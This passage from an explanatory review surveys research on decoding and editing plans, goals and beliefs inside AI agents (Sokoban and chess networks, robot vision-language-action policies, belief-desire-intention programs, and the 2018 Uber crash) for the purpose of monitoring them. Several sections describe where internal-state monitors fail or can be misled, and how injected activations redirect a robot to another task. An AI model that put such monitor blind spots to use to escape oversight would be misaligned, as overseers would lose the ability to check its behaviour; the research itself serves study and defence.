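To test whether the plans control behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited them. For each label k, a probe has a vector wₖ of 32 weights. Adding this vector to the memory g at a square pushes the network towards representing that label there:

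g′ = g + wₖ

The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for one box. In each level, they added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, repeating the edits as the agent moved. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried random vectors of similar size.

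| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked much better than the random vectors, but the success of the random vectors varied widely from one set to another, so some sets must have redirected the agent quite often. The box results at layer 3 are the clearest comparison. When the researchers left out the "never" vectors, edits to the agent's path lost much of their effect, while edits to the box's route lost less, so redirecting the agent depended heavily on closing the short path.

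These edits changed the route but not the outcome, since the boxes still had to reach their targets. This is some evidence that the plan can change while the goal stays the same. It is less clear whether the plan is separate from beliefs about the board. A "never" vector might make the network represent a square as one it will not use or as one it cannot use, and the agent would avoid the square either way.

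### Path channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that much of the plan can be read without a probe. They studied another DRC network with three layers and three ticks. Like the maze network's activations, its memory is divided into channels that each cover the whole board. Each layer has 32 channels, and the researchers inspected all 96.

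They identified 59 "path channels", most of which represent a box or the agent moving in a particular direction. In the example, a box-down channel would be high at A1 and A2, and a box-right channel at A3 and B3. The remaining 37 channels mostly mark targets, hold the next action or have no clear meaning.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others the period after that. This lets the network plan to push two boxes across the same square at different times. If one box will move right across a square and another will later move down across it, a long-term channel stores the downward push until the first box has passed. The value then moves to a short-term channel. A monitor that read only the short-term channels would miss the later push.

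The network's weights show how it builds a route. A kernel is a small grid of weights that a layer uses to update each square from the values around it. In an idealised version of the example, the kernels work as follows:

1. Encoder kernels start the route at both ends. They activate "down" at A1, where the box is, and "right" at B3, from which one push reaches the target.
2. A forward kernel extends "down" from A1 to A2, because a box pushed down from A1 arrives at A2. A backward kernel extends "right" from B3 to A3, because a box pushed right from A3 arrives at B3.
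3. A turn kernel connects "down" at A2 to "right" at A3, which joins the two halves.
4. Negative contributions at the target and at obstacles stop the route from running on past them.

Taufeeque and colleagues regard these kernels as part of a learned world model, because they encode where each push would move a box.

The same kernels let the network abandon a path that leads to a dead end. Where the path runs into a wall, a negative value appears and spreads back along the path, weakening it until an alternative can replace it. In one level, the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network tried to complete its route through the wall. They then repeated this edit at points in 512 levels where the network had been about to abandon part of a path. The edit preserved that part in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term channels,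 where negative values also have other uses.

The box in the example could equally well go right twice and then down twice. At first the network represents both routes, so "down" and "right" are both active at A1. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, and soon only the slightly stronger one is active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights between two competing channels, both routes stayed active. A monitor that reads the plan too early may therefore find a route that the network is about to discard.

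The network usually chooses a short route, but only because short routes tend to connect first. The researchers started the network with two partly completed routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one. When the longer route was instead three squares short, it chose the shorter one. The training reward penalises every step, yet the path channels do not seem to represent the length of a route. An observer who saw the agent take short routes in ordinary levels could wrongly conclude that it compares their lengths.

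### How well the channels explain behaviour

Taufeeque and colleagues tested how much the network depends on the information these channels carry over from earlier steps. They erased the channels' stored values and let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, against 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

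They also edited channels to make the agent take a different next action, and compared the success rate with edits based on probes:

| What the researchers edited | Success using channels | Success using probes |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

The difference is small for boxes, given margins of error of about two points on each figure, but large for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute it to the probes, which also put weight on channels that correlate with the plan without controlling it. Agent channels score lower than box channels because they affect the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Editing the channels that hold the next action worked at least 98.9 per cent of the time, but those channels are so close to the output that this provides little evidence about the plan.

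The probe score of 20.7 per cent and the 98.8 per cent that Bush and colleagues achieved come from different tests. The probe score measures changes to a single action in ordinary levels, while Bush and colleagues repeated their edits over many steps in levels designed to offer a second path.

Taufeeque and colleagues then examined four more networks, trained from different random starting weights. An automatic method found 28 to 36 box and agent channels in each. All four had forward and backward extension kernels, and most showed clear competition between directions. This supports the account of how the plan is stored and built, although the ablation and editing scores come only from the first network. A monitor would still need new labels for each network. The automatic labels for box and agent channels had an F1 score of 0.74 when checked against the researchers' manual labels.

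The researchers do not know what makes the agent sometimes switch from one box to another and then return to the first. Moving the agent or an obstacle by one square can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. On boards much larger than those used in training, the path values fade before the route is complete. Strengthening the recurrent weights helped the network solve some of these levels, but strengthening them too much made the values chaotic.

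### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies its policy network without the search, so that the network chooses a move in a single pass. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as one position in a sequence, so researchers can read its activations square by square.

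In one puzzle used to study the chess network Leela, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. To test whether Leela takes the later move into account, the researchers patched in activations from a slightly altered position, one square and one layer at a time. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network.

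In layer 10, patching the destination square of the third move, counting both players' moves (h4 in this puzzle), had an unusually large effect, on average enough to reduce a 50 per cent probability for the correct first move to 13 per cent. Excluding that square, the first move's destination and the altered square, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect large enough to reduce 50 per cent only to about 37 per cent.

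Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that carries information from the destination square of the third move to that of the first. In over a tenth of the puzzles, blocking this one connection was enough to reduce a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

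The puzzles were a favourable test for look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues started with about 900,000 and kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In 83 per cent of these, the opponent's reply was to the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. The results show that the network can look ahead, but not how often it does so in ordinary play. The study followed only one line of moves per puzzle, so it did not test whether Leela compares alternatives.

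*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh they were only somewhat better than probes on a random network. The results also depended strongly on the type of puzzle. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where the first move landed and the third move landed elsewhere, especially if checkmate followed.

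Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two almost equally good first moves. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, which suggests that it considers the later consequences of both. But Cruz cautions that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. This distinction may not matter for monitoring if the decoded moves reliably influence the network's choice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes cases where the network finds a good line but learned preferences override it, and a monitor needs to allow for these.

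### Beyond boards with known rules

The DRC and Leela networks both keep separate activations for each square, so the researchers knew where to look. Bush and colleagues found preliminary evidence of similar plans in a Sokoban network with no recurrent memory, in DRC networks of other sizes, and in one that plays a simplified Pac-Man. All of these also arrange their activations as a grid. The researchers expect other agents, such as some that control simulated joints, to lack this arrangement. For those agents, researchers would have to use a probe to search a whole layer.

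Even with a grid, the best place to read a plan may not be the best place to change it. In a DRC with nine layers and one tick per move, probes read box routes slightly better at layer 8 than at layer 6, but edits worked much better at layer 6.

Language models have no board, but they can represent their future output. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) suggests that whether a model uses these representations depends on its size and architecture, and that a strong probe result does not guarantee that the model uses them.

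Known rules made the work easier too. Researchers could infer from Sokoban's rules that box pushes would be worth probing, and the chess puzzles came with the best sequence of moves. Engineers have no comparable rules for a hospital robot, which might plan to wait for a porter or follow a trolley through a door. They could label recordings with what the robot did next, as Bush and colleagues did with Sokoban, but this would mislabel recordings in which the robot formed a plan and then abandoned it.

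The Sokoban and chess networks also receive the whole board as input, so their plans do not depend on inferences about hidden squares. A delivery robot may plan a route through a blocked corridor that is out of view and that it represents as open. Researchers could study a simple version of this problem in Sokoban by training a network with part of the board hidden, then checking whether its planned routes cross hidden walls.

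## What has been found inside robot policies

Unlike the Sokoban and chess networks, robot policies have to work from camera images and produce motor commands. Many recent ones are vision-language-action models, which are built on a network already trained on web data to relate images to text. Given camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", the model outputs arm movements. These models do well on standard tests, but *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) points out that their performance drops sharply after simple changes, such as a new camera viewpoint, and that watching the robot shows what went wrong but not why.

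### From instruction to movement

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe the usual design, which works in three stages:

1. A vision encoder divides each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. Many policies combine an encoder trained on captioned images, which helps to identify objects, with one trained on images alone, which captures shape and position more precisely.
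2. The language backbone, a transformer, processes these vectors together with the words of the instruction. Many policies also supply the arm's joint angles and the state of its gripper.
3. An action decoder converts the result into movement. For a single arm, one action is typically seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it.

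OpenVLA, an open-weight policy, divides the range of each of the seven numbers in an action into 256 bins and picks one, much as a language model picks the next word. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a second, smaller transformer called the action expert, which uses the backbone's activations at every layer and outputs a chunk of 50 actions at once. The robot can carry out several of these actions before the policy processes another image.

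The action expert produces each chunk by flow matching, which Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) explain in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* Training mixes a demonstrated chunk x₁ with random noise x₀,

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

for t between 0 and 1, and adjusts the network to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from the mixture, the images and the instruction. Suppose one number in the chunk should be 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. At t = 0.5 the mixture is 0.2, and the correct velocity is 1.2. In operation the expert starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps, each a tenth of the predicted velocity, which here leads from −0.4 to 0.8.

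### Why robot policies are harder to read

Researchers often work out what a language model's activations represent by looking at which words they make more likely. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that this method does not transfer to robots, because they output movements rather than words. A gripper may make the same two-centimetre downward movement to grasp a bowl or to put one down. Some newer policies write out reasoning before they act, but many output only numbers.

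Data from real robots also lacks a record of the true state of the world. In Sokoban, the game program stores the position of every box, but a camera image comes with no record of whether the robot's gripper has a firm hold on a bowl. Simulators keep such records, which is one reason most of these experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

Causal tests take longer too. An edit to one movement affects every later camera image, so researchers have to let the robot finish the task to find out whether the edit mattered. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, ran such tests on a version of OpenVLA. They divided each task into phases and ran it many times, each time replacing a different combination of inputs across the phases (for example, the instruction in the first phase and one camera's images in the last). From these runs they estimated how much each input contributed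 to success in each phase. The input that contributed most changed between phases in 25 of 30 tasks, so a test at a single moment could easily mislead.

### Probing OpenVLA for symbolic states

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for symbolic facts inside OpenVLA. They recorded five successful runs of each of ten LIBERO tasks and used the simulator to label every frame. The labels covered 224 possible facts about objects, such as on(bowl, plate), and 12 about the action, such as grasped(bowl) and should-move-towards(plate). They then trained one linear probe for each kind of fact on each of the backbone's 33 layers.

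Accuracy was above 90 per cent for both object facts and action facts at most layers. Lu and colleagues had expected object facts to appear in earlier layers, but found no such order.

These accuracies are less impressive than they look. The researchers dropped labels that were true in fewer than 1 per cent or more than 99 per cent of frames, but did not balance the rest, so a probe could still score well on a rare fact by always predicting "false". The camera also shows most of these facts directly, so the accuracies should be compared with those of a probe on the vision encoder's output.

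The labels are also a problem for monitoring because they describe what was true in the simulator during successful runs, when the policy was probably seldom wrong about anything important. A probe trained on them has had little chance to learn to recognize false beliefs. Similarly, the label should-move-towards(plate) records what the assigned task required at that moment, so it would be the same even if the policy were heading for the plate's usual position without representing the plate.

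Lu and colleagues fed the readings from the best layers into DIARC, a cognitive architecture (a program that reasons with explicit symbols and rules). DIARC stores the readings as its own beliefs and can check them for contradictions, such as a bowl that is both on the plate and inside the drawer. A contradiction shows an error, which could be in the policy or the probe. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses probes to monitor π0.5 during operation.

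### Replaying one task in another scene

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested whether a policy that puts soup in a basket is responding to the soup and the basket or repeating a movement. Watching the policy in normal operation can't settle this if the objects are always where they were in the demonstrations. The maze-running mouse posed the same problem when the cheese was always in the corner. When the researchers moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the policy put the soup on the floor, which suggests it was repeating a movement rather than responding to the basket's position.

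Researchers recorded π0.5's activations while it carried out one task. They then ran the policy in a different scene with a different instruction, and at every time step they replaced the activations in the last two layers of the action expert with the recorded ones. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, the robot's movements were closer in direction to those of the first task than to those of the task it was given. It completed the given task only 2.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers used random vectors of the same size instead, the movements were closer to those of the first task about half the time, as expected by chance.

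The 99.6 per cent figure does not mean that the robot repeated the first task exactly. In a smaller test, the researchers shuffled the recorded time steps, and 87 per cent of episodes still counted as following the first task. When they compared the gripper's whole path instead, it was closer to the first task's path in 91 per cent of episodes on one set of tasks, 86 per cent on another, and only 46 per cent on a set of longer tasks, where injection often cut the run short and distorted the comparison.

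The effect also varies between policies. With near ties excluded, OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs, scored 96 per cent and X-VLA almost 100, but SmolVLA scored only 52 and GR00T N1.5 only 57. With ties included, OpenVLA-OFT falls to 78 per cent and X-VLA to 40, while π0.5 stays at 99.6.

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a physical arm, a UR10e, with a π0.5 policy that they had trained on seven table-top tasks. One task was to put a soft toy in a bowl, and another was to stack a grey block on a blue one. The table shows how often the arm carried out the other task instead of the one in its instruction:

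| Activations in the last two layers | Told to move the toy, stacked the blocks | Told to stack the blocks, moved the toy |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded from the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| Left alone | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random, same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight unsuccessful runs, the arm reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. The researchers then moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper there. If another block was there, the arm picked it up.

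### A goal, a stored movement, or both

The injected state mostly encodes a movement. Little computation remains after the last two layers of the action expert, and Grant and colleagues report that overwriting the state in those layers while reusing the original noise reproduces the recorded action exactly. The injection is therefore close to replaying recorded motor commands, which would move the robot to the old position wherever the object was.

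For the same reason, the 50 runs do not show that π0.5 normally ignores where objects are. Without the injection, it reached for the displaced object. The evidence that policies depend on remembered positions comes from failures that occurred without any editing of activations, such as the soup on the floor. On LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of the benchmark that moves the objects, π0.5's success rate drops from 92–98 per cent to 8–38 per cent.

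Even these failures have two possible explanations. The policy may be repeating a trained movement, which would resemble habitual control, or it may be representing the object in the wrong place, which would be a false belief. Suning Huang and co-workers attribute similar failures to changes in the vision encoder during fine-tuning. Grant and colleagues reply that their own probes can still decode the relevant information with over 99 per cent accuracy. But the probe with that accuracy identifies the kind of instruction, not the positions of objects, so it does not show which explanation is right.

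There is better evidence of a goal in the backbone. In scenes where the robot could do several things, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. π0.5 completed the chosen task in 139 of 150 episodes with the real instruction, but in only 12 with the filler. Next they kept the filler and added a single vector to the activations at the instruction's positions in an early layer of the backbone. The vector was the average difference between the activations under the real instruction and under the filler. This raised successes to 113, while a random vector gave 6 and a vector from a different task gave 2.

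That vector meets much of the definition of a goal-like state, because adding it determines which outcome the robot brings about. Similar edits worked on three of the other four policies. But the researchers supplied a goal only when the robot had none, so they did not test whether the vector could override a competing instruction. They also computed it from runs in the same scene, so it may encode where the objects were as well as what to do with them.

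π0.5 therefore seems to contain both, with a goal in the backbone and a movement in the action expert. Grant and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for policies divided in this way. A robot that moves confidently to the wrong place probably has a fault in the action expert, and one that never commits to a movement probably has a fault in the backbone. They derived the rule from faults that they had introduced themselves, and a wrong goal in the backbone could also send a robot confidently to the wrong place.

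### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into candidate concepts without labels. It rewrites a policy's activations h as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

z = TopK(W h + b),  ĥ = D z + c

The numbers in z are called features. TopK keeps the largest few, often 64, and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. Each feature is meant to represent one thing, whereas a single activation usually contributes to several, but somebody still has to work out what each feature represents. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) adds that features can provide a common basis for comparing different robot models, which probes alone do not.

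Jin and colleagues tie features to events in the robot's behaviour. They find the moments when the gripper's path changes direction, group similar moments across runs of the same task (such as approaching or releasing the bowl), and rank features by how sharply their activity changes at those moments. They then switch off the top features one at a time and let the robot carry out the whole task. To avoid disturbing anything else, they add only the resulting change in the reconstruction to the original activations.

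| Where | No edit | Event-linked feature off | Feature with high average activity off | Random feature off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, features selected by their link to events matter more than features selected only for being active. In π0.5's backbone, no single feature matters much, but in its action expert, switching off almost any highly ranked feature stops the robot from succeeding. This is better evidence of the action expert's fragility than of what the features mean. Switching off features chosen for one task also harmed other tasks about as much, so many of these features probably support arm control in general.

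Gentler edits were more informative. Multiplying one action-expert feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher, and another feature in a second task added 7.2 centimetres. The robot succeeded in all 50 of these trials. The first feature came from a random sample rather than the event ranking, so the ranking does not find every feature that shapes behaviour.

The dictionary also leaves out information that the policy needs. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the success rate fell from 68 to 35 per cent at the last layer. It fell almost to zero at three earlier layers, even though the reconstruction captured over 99 per cent of the variance at two of them. Because the events come from the gripper's path alone, the method would miss an object slipping from the gripper while the arm kept moving normally. On a real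 robot told to approach red or yellow chips, scaling features changed how close the arm came to the right chips but did not reliably control which colour it approached.

### How instructions affect the action

Grant and colleagues found that policies often act without regard to what an instruction means. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. Changing the name of the object in the instruction did not significantly change where the arm ended up. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96 per cent of the time with no instruction, presumably because the scene made the task obvious. Yet probes could tell the different kinds of instruction apart almost perfectly. A monitor using such a probe could report "do not pick up the bowl" while the robot was picking it up.

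In October 2026, Wulff and Cangelosi examined which parts of an instruction affect the computation in two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They altered the instructions in 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO and measured how much each layer of the action expert contributed to the resulting change. Both policies reacted strongly to reversed directions, such as "right" for "left", and to an empty instruction, but weakly to instructions that named an object not in the scene. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as replacing the object's name with a synonym.

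Patching each layer separately is slow, so the researchers mainly used attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients. The estimates correlated at 0.95 with exact patching in GR00T but at only 0.09 in π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, exact patching also found a strong effect, but with the opposite sign. The results for π0.5 are therefore less certain.

Wulff and Cangelosi stress that they measured influence, not understanding. They compared every prediction with the original demonstration. If "left" becomes "right", the policy's prediction will depart from the demonstration whether the policy understands the change or is merely confused by it. Telling these cases apart would require letting the robot act and checking whether it moves right.

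### Steering towards success

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, also published in October, tried to make π0.5 succeed more often without retraining it. They chose 15 simulated tasks with altered backgrounds or object positions, at which the policy succeeded only some of the time. For each task they collected up to ten successful and ten failed runs and trained linear classifiers to recognise failure from the action expert's activations. In new runs they shifted the activations r along a classifier's weight vector v:

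r′ = r + sα (‖r‖ / ‖v‖) v

Here α sets the strength of the shift, and s is either +1 or −1. The average success rate rose from 44.4 to 66.2 per cent, while shifts in a random direction left it at 44.0. On a real robot that had to remove a memory module from a motherboard and unplug a USB connector, successes rose from 18 to 38 in 100 attempts.

The vector v points towards failure, so s = −1 moves the activations away from it. Lei and colleagues chose the sign by trial. The sign that worked was +1 in 5 of the 12 simulated tasks that improved and in both real ones. In those tasks the robot did better when its activations moved towards what the classifier recognised as failure. The researchers suggest that v represents some quantity that a task can need more or less of. A classifier that predicts failure well can therefore be a poor guide to correcting it.

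It is also unclear what the edits change. In one task with rearranged objects, the unedited policy often picked up butter instead of soup, and steering raised its success rate from 39 to 90 per cent. The edit may have corrected the goal, or a false belief about which object was the soup, or a tendency to reach for the soup's usual place. In another version of the task, where the policy confused soup with salad dressing, the same steering vector lowered the success rate from about 59 to 46 per cent.

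### Robot policies and the four tests

Robot policies do best on the test of use. Edits to the backbone can supply a missing goal, and edits to the action expert can replace one movement with another. The policies also pass part of the decoding test, since probes can read many facts about objects and tasks. But most of those facts are visible in the image or stated in the instruction, so the probe results don't yet show that the policy inferred anything beyond its inputs.

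The evidence that a policy's goal can be edited independently of its movements is weak. Grant and colleagues identified the 20 activations, out of 1,024 in an action-expert layer, that best distinguished between tasks, and copied them from one task's run into another's. In three of five pairs of tasks, the robot still completed its original task every time. They take this as evidence that the goal and the movement are separable in that layer. But if the 20 activations controlled the goal, the robot should have switched to the other task. The result fits at least as well with a policy that has already chosen its task by that stage and makes little use of these activations.

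None of these experiments edits both the policy's goal and its representation of where an object such as the bowl is, and checks that each edit leaves the other unchanged. The goal vector in π0.5's backbone is a promising start, but nobody has checked whether adding it also changes the policy's representation of the scene.

Readings are also unreliable in new conditions. Grant and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on X-VLA's activations in LIBERO, where it captured 99 per cent of the variance at the first layer. With a different simulated robot, it captured 34 per cent at the first layer and none by the middle of the network. Fine-tuning a policy for a new robot changes the policy's internal representations, so engineers would have to repeat the tests each time they retrained it.

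## Agents built with explicit beliefs, goals and plans

Engineers can avoid much of the retesting that probes require by building the agent to store its beliefs, goals or plans in a fixed place. A monitor can then check that place, but the state stored there can still represent something other than its label, and the agent may act on other information instead.

### Belief-desire-intention programs

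The oldest designs of this kind are programs that people write by hand. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe an agent with three separate data structures. Its beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are the objectives it might pursue, and its intentions are the courses of action it has committed to. If the delivery robot ran such a program, it would repeat the following cycle:

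1. It reads a queue of new events, such as a delivery request or a closure notice, and lists the options for responding to them.
2. It selects some of these options and adds them to its intentions.
3. It carries out the next action that its intentions call for.
4. It adds any new outside events to the queue.
5. It drops desires and intentions that it has fulfilled or that have become impossible.

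The options come from plans that programmers write in advance. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition that must hold before the plan can start, and a body of actions and subgoals. For example, a delivery request might trigger a plan for the short route, which requires the belief that the corridor is open and consists of driving through it and handing over the package. The robot can act only through these plans, so it can't bypass its stated beliefs and intentions.

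The beliefs in Rao and Georgeff's practical version are cruder than a belief state. They are simple statements about the present that cannot include probabilities, alternatives or conditions. The robot can believe that the corridor is closed, but not that it is probably closed or that one of two corridors is closed.

Intentions are separate from beliefs and desires because the world can change while the agent is deciding what to do. If an agent reconsidered everything after each change, it might never act in time, but if it never reconsidered, it would carry on with plans that no longer made sense. Rao and Georgeff let designers choose how firmly an agent commits to its intentions. In OASIS, their air-traffic system, which was being tested at Sydney airport, one agent worked out the landing order. It kept to that order until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed the next one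 could arrive on time. A change in the wind altered its beliefs but not necessarily the landing order.

An agent's commitment to earlier decisions makes it harder to test whether the agent uses a belief. If an experimenter edits the belief and the agent carries on as before, the agent may still use the belief but be committed to what it already decided. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program, the experimenter can check for this commitment by reading the intention and the condition for dropping it.

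### Verified decisions and unverified perception

Because a BDI program is explicit, a computer can check its decisions exhaustively before anyone uses it. This is called model checking. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, replace the usual safety property,

□ ¬bad

which says that nothing bad ever happens, with

□ B ¬bad

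where □ means "at all future moments" and B means "the agent believes". The second property concerns only the agent's beliefs and choices, so the checker does not need a model of the physical world. For the delivery robot, a useful property of this kind is that it never chooses to enter a corridor it believes to be closed.

The checker AJPF examines the actual code that the agent will run, according to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022). The checker first works out what information could reach the agent from its sensors, then runs the program on every possible combination of that information. Ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 combinations per cycle, so the search can become very large.

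Dennis and colleagues stress that the guarantee covers the system's decisions, not their effects in the world. A robot that never detects barriers would pass the check on closed corridors, since it would never believe a corridor was closed.

Luckcuck and colleagues propose a design that confines neural networks to narrower jobs, such as classifying images, and leaves the main decisions to a BDI agent. Their example is a rover that inspects drums of nuclear waste. An inspector asks why the rover can't go to a certain waypoint. The agent evaluates the instruction without moving the rover, finds that its map puts the waypoint too close to a drum, and gives that as the reason. This answer faithfully explains the decision, but it can still be wrong about the waypoint if the map is inaccurate. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet implemented the design.

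Verifying the perception network is much harder, partly because nobody can state precisely what it should do. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) asks how to specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. Existing work mostly checks that small changes to an image do not alter the network's answer. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out that a vehicle also needs properties that hold over time, such as object permanence, which requires it to treat a person who passes behind a van as still being there.

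Neural network verification also generally works only for networks of modest size, and realistic sensors are hard to model, as *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) notes. Engineers can instead measure how often the network errs and use those error rates to verify the rest of the system, but error rates pooled across different conditions can be misleading. If a camera is right 95 per cent of the time by day and 60 per cent at night, the average, with day and night weighted equally, is 77.5 per cent, which is too low for day and too high for night.

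In a third approach, from *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the network outputs a set of possible states instead of one. Engineers use examples with known answers to calibrate how often the set includes the true state. A safety filter could then allow only actions that are safe in every state in the set. The set makes the network's uncertainty explicit, but the calibration holds only while conditions resemble the examples used for it.

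### The Uber test-vehicle crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its software was modular. One part detected and classified objects, another predicted their paths, and a third planned the car's movements. Each part passed its results on in a form that people could read, so investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board, the NTSB, could reconstruct what the system had taken the woman to be:

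| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | System's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the car's path | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between next lane and stationary | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
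| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | recognizes an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

The sensors had followed the woman for more than five seconds, but the system discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's classification. It then had no record of her movement across the road, so it assumed she had the typical goal of her new class. It expected a bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along the lane, and it treated an object classed as "other" as stationary because that class had no goal. Even if the system had recognized her as a pedestrian, it would not have assigned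 her the goal of crossing the road, because it did not give that goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks.

At 3.9 seconds the car was about 74 metres from the point of impact and moving at 20 metres per second. It would have needed about 42 metres to stop under the system's limits on how hard it could brake and how fast braking could build up, so a correct prediction at that moment would have left enough room to stop.

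By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to stop within those limits. The design also suppressed emergency braking for one second, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms, and did not apply maximum braking just to make a crash less severe. It relied on the operator to intervene but gave no alert when the suppression began. For most of the last six seconds, she was looking down, away from the road.

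The system's beliefs were readable, but nothing checked them during the drive. A monitor could have detected that the system kept reclassifying one object from vehicle to unknown and back, and slowed the car until the classification settled. Such a monitor might also have slowed the car for many harmless objects, the problem that led Uber to suppress braking.

A safety system that did not read these beliefs would probably have helped more. The car, a Volvo, came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

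The readable record was most useful after the crash, when it showed engineers which rules had produced the false prediction. Uber changed those rules. The new version of the software kept an object's history when its classification changed, could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, and could brake to reduce the force of a crash. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on.

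### A learned belief with a fixed place

In Uber's system, people had specified what each part passed to the next. A designer can also give a learned policy a readable belief and let training determine how the policy uses it. Xiao (2026), in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, proposes a recurrent network that summarizes its history as a mean μ and an uncertainty Σ. The policy and the value function receive only these two quantities:

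π(a | μ, Σ) and V(μ, Σ)

The uncertainty matters because the same average can justify very different degrees of confidence. In Xiao's test task, a hidden label z is either +1 or −1, and each observation is z plus random noise. The size of the noise, σ, is also hidden and varies between episodes. The agent can wait for another observation, for a reward of −0.05, or guess z, for a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

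Suppose the agent's first two observations average 0.5. If the labels are equally likely at the start and the agent knows σ, the odds in favour of +1 are exp(2 × 1/σ²), where 1 is the sum of the observations. At σ = 0.5, the probability of +1 is above 0.999, and the agent should guess. At σ = 1.2, the probability is only 0.80, so another observation may be worthwhile.

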